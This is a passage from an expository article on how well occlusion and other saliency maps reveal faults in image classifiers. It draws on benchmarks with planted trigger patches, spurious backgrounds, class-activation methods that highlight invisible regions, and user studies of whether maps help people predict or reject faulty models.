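A fault in the background would be a harder test. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds that all appeared against the sky and dogs that all appeared in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network chose the animal paired with that background in training 97% of the time. The researchers compared 15 kinds of map with one that marked only the background, but they didn't include occlusion. A small occlusion window would probably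 produce a faint map here, because most of the background stays visible wherever the window goes.

### Larger triggers

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) had already included occlusion in a debugging test, in *What Do You See?*, though Casper and colleagues knew of no such test. Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 networks and tested seven methods on 100 photographs. Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide.

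Lin and colleagues drew a box around the brightest part of each map and measured the box's overlap with the trigger, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They also replaced the pixels inside the box with those from the original photograph, before the trigger was added, and checked whether the network returned to the right label. Using the original pixels avoids the usual problem of choosing a fill. The table gives the results for occlusion when the trigger was at a random position.

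| Trigger width | ResNet-50, overlap | ResNet-50, label restored | VGG-16, overlap | AlexNet, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.68 | 92% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 40 pixels | 0.20 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 60 pixels | 0.11 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.23 |

On ResNet-50, occlusion had the best overlap of the seven methods for the smallest trigger and the worst for the other two. With triggers in the bottom right corner, its overlap did not decline steadily (0.50, 0.24 and 0.54 on ResNet-50). Lin and colleagues suggest that windows on a fixed grid fit a trigger in the corner better than one at a random position.

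These results seem to contradict those of Casper and colleagues, whose patches were 64 pixels wide. The overlap measure explains part of the difference. If a map marks a 60-pixel trigger perfectly but has a stray bright spot some distance away, the box might grow to 180 by 180 pixels, and the overlap would fall to 0.11. But such a box would still contain the trigger, so replacing its contents would remove the trigger. Since the right label returned in only 15% of cases, most of the boxes must have missed something important.

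Window size is a more likely cause. Lin and colleagues used default settings for every method and acknowledge that other settings might work better. They also found that a network can still give the wrong label after most of the trigger's pixels are gone. A window much smaller than the trigger would therefore change the score very little wherever it was placed, just as small windows failed to detect the large tennis ball. This explanation is hard to check against Casper and colleagues' results because they don't give a window size in their description of the methods.

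Both benchmarks used only convolutional networks, so good results for occlusion on a ResNet-50 may not hold for a vision transformer, which can respond differently to hidden patches.

### Checking for false alarms

A map should also leave a suspicious feature unmarked if the classifier ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a hospital's tag to X-rays of hands. One network had learned to associate the tag with young children, while another, trained on X-rays without the tag, rarely changed its answer when the tag appeared.

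The second network's maps should not have highlighted the tag. But on X-rays and photographs of dogs, four gradient-based methods produced maps whose similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.41 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. Someone using these maps to look for faults could easily have rejected a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion.

These experiments suggest a way to test your own settings before you trust a map.

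1. Fine-tune a copy of your classifier on data in which a small share of the images have a trigger and a wrong label. Casper and colleagues used one image in 3,000.
2. Check on new images that the trigger changes the label. Adebayo and colleagues required a success rate above 85% for the faulty model and below 10% for the sound one.
3. Put the original pixels back piece by piece to find out which parts of the trigger the network needs. Use those parts as the true map.
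4. Try triggers smaller and larger than your window. Include pairs of patches where either is enough, and pairs where the network needs both.
5. Make maps of the original classifier for the same images. If they also mark the trigger, the method produces false alarms.

The copy's weights differ from the original classifier's, so a good result on the copy supports the method and its settings but doesn't prove that any particular map of the original is right.

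### Regions the classifier can't see

Occlusion has one exact guarantee against false alarms. A classifier can't see a region R if it gives the same score to any two images that are identical outside R. An image and a copy of it with R hidden are identical outside R, so

score(x) − score(x with R hidden) = 0

If a classifier ignores a region, covering that region gives a drop of zero. This holds for every fill and every kind of network, however strange the altered image looks, as long as the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. But a drop of zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the region, since it can also come from the choice of fill or from redundant evidence.

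Some popular methods lack this guarantee. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, summarised at IJCAI 2025) modified a VGG16 network so that it can't use the bottom 54 rows of a 224-pixel image. They permanently set to zero the weights that carry information from those rows to the final layers. The network still put the right label first for 66.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this change.

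They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part, and applied eight class activation methods, including Grad-CAM. These methods combine the feature maps of a late layer into a heatmap. The table shows the strength of the heatmap in the invisible part relative to the whole heatmap, where strength is the square root of the sum of squared values.

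| Method | Pairs of photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A map with the same value everywhere would get 49%, so EigenCAM did worse than a map with no information. The other methods did better, but all except HiResCAM assigned importance to an object that could not have affected the score.

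Most of these methods give each feature map a single weight for the whole image. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with an activity of 1, and the score is 2 × (upper) + 0 × (lower). The gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them into a weight of 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, so both positions get a value of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each position by its own gradient and gets 2 and 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, even in the part that can't affect the network's output.

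They didn't test occlusion, but the guarantee follows from the definition. It applies to whole windows, though, not to every pixel of the finished map. As in the earlier example with averaged windows, a window that lies partly over a visible region can give credit to the invisible pixels it covers. With a 32-pixel window and a stride of 8, the lowest window that still touches the visible part of this network's input reaches 30 rows into the invisible part, so only the last 24 rows are certain to be zero. Hiding exactly one region and measuring the change in the score before any averaging tests whether that region is visible to the classifier.

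### Do the maps help people find faults?

A correct map is useful for debugging only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 participants and six methods, including occlusion. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. They repeated both steps twice with new examples.

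People predicted a classifier's answers in three tasks. The first classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. The second sorted leaves into two plant families. The third was a standard ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly after the last set of examples.

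| Aid | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Across all three rounds, occlusion helped significantly with the wolves and huskies (p = 0.01) but not with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves and huskies, even though it can assign importance to regions that a network doesn't see. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores did not predict how useful a method was to people.

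They suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show only where the evidence is. If a map marks the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the classifier relies on their shape, size or colour. The maps were less useful when the marked regions looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, and many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

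The other studies did not test sliding-window occlusion, but they show how easily people can miss a fault. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw each classifier's answers and gradient-based maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For a classifier that relied on the background, the median rating was 2 for two of the map methods and 3 for the third. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't mark what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. They were much more decisive about a classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see its wrong answers.

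The 2022 study had 200 participants, some of whom knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. Among those who didn't know, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without an aid and 3 with each of three aids: SmoothGrad maps, a list of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user names. A rating of 3 is neutral, so none of the aids led people to reject the model. The training images also lowered the rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, which suggests the images made people more cautious in general. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

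*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective at revealing faults the user doesn't know about. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, April 2025) asked 166 people to estimate a classifier's accuracy on 12 classes after seeing three maps for each class. The average error was 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation (a gradient method that keeps only positive signals) and 21.3 with LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best results on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, but people's estimates were more accurate on average with Grad-CAM. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

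### Maps or examples?

Casper and colleagues argue that attribution may add nothing to what people can learn by looking directly at how a network handles validation images. They cite *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), in which 320 lay people judged whether a classifier's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most groups also got a visual aid. A third of the images were adversarial.

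| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest training images with the predicted label worked best, significantly better than Grad-CAM. In a small test with 11 experts, accuracy was also higher with these images than with Grad-CAM (77% compared with 68%). On dog breeds, both the nearest images and extremal perturbation made people significantly less accurate than confidence alone. Extremal perturbation is the aid in this study closest to occlusion.

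This supports Casper and colleagues' argument less strongly than it seems to. Before each question, all participants, including those with maps, saw three random training images of the predicted class, so the experiment compared different additions to a set of examples. Participants also checked one label at a time, which is different from finding a fault that affects many images.

The opposite view is that simple tools like occlusion and top-ranked examples work, and that more complicated methods have not yet been shown to work better. The benchmark by Casper and colleagues supports this for occlusion, at least for compact patches. For top-ranked examples, the main support comes from Borowski and colleagues, whose participants predicted a unit's activity better from natural images than from synthetic ones.

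The two views conflict less than they appear to, because ranking images by score is a way of inspecting examples. They disagree about whether a map adds anything. In the study by Colin and colleagues, the group without maps studied 15 images with the classifier's answers, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Occlusion maps improved on that group's results by 15 percentage points for wolves and huskies but not for foxes. A map seems to help when the examples contain two possible causes in different places, such as an animal and snow. Well-chosen examples, such as a husky on grass and a wolf on grass, might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test this.

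Neither approach can find a trigger that is missing from the available images. If one in 3,000 images had a patch, about 430 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs would contain one, and ranking the photographs by their "bullfrog" score might reveal the emoji. But a clean validation set would have no images with the emoji. For such cases, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that generate images to raise the score of the wrong class. For each method, 100 people tried to identify the trigger from the generated images, choosing among eight options. With the best method, they were right less than half of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.
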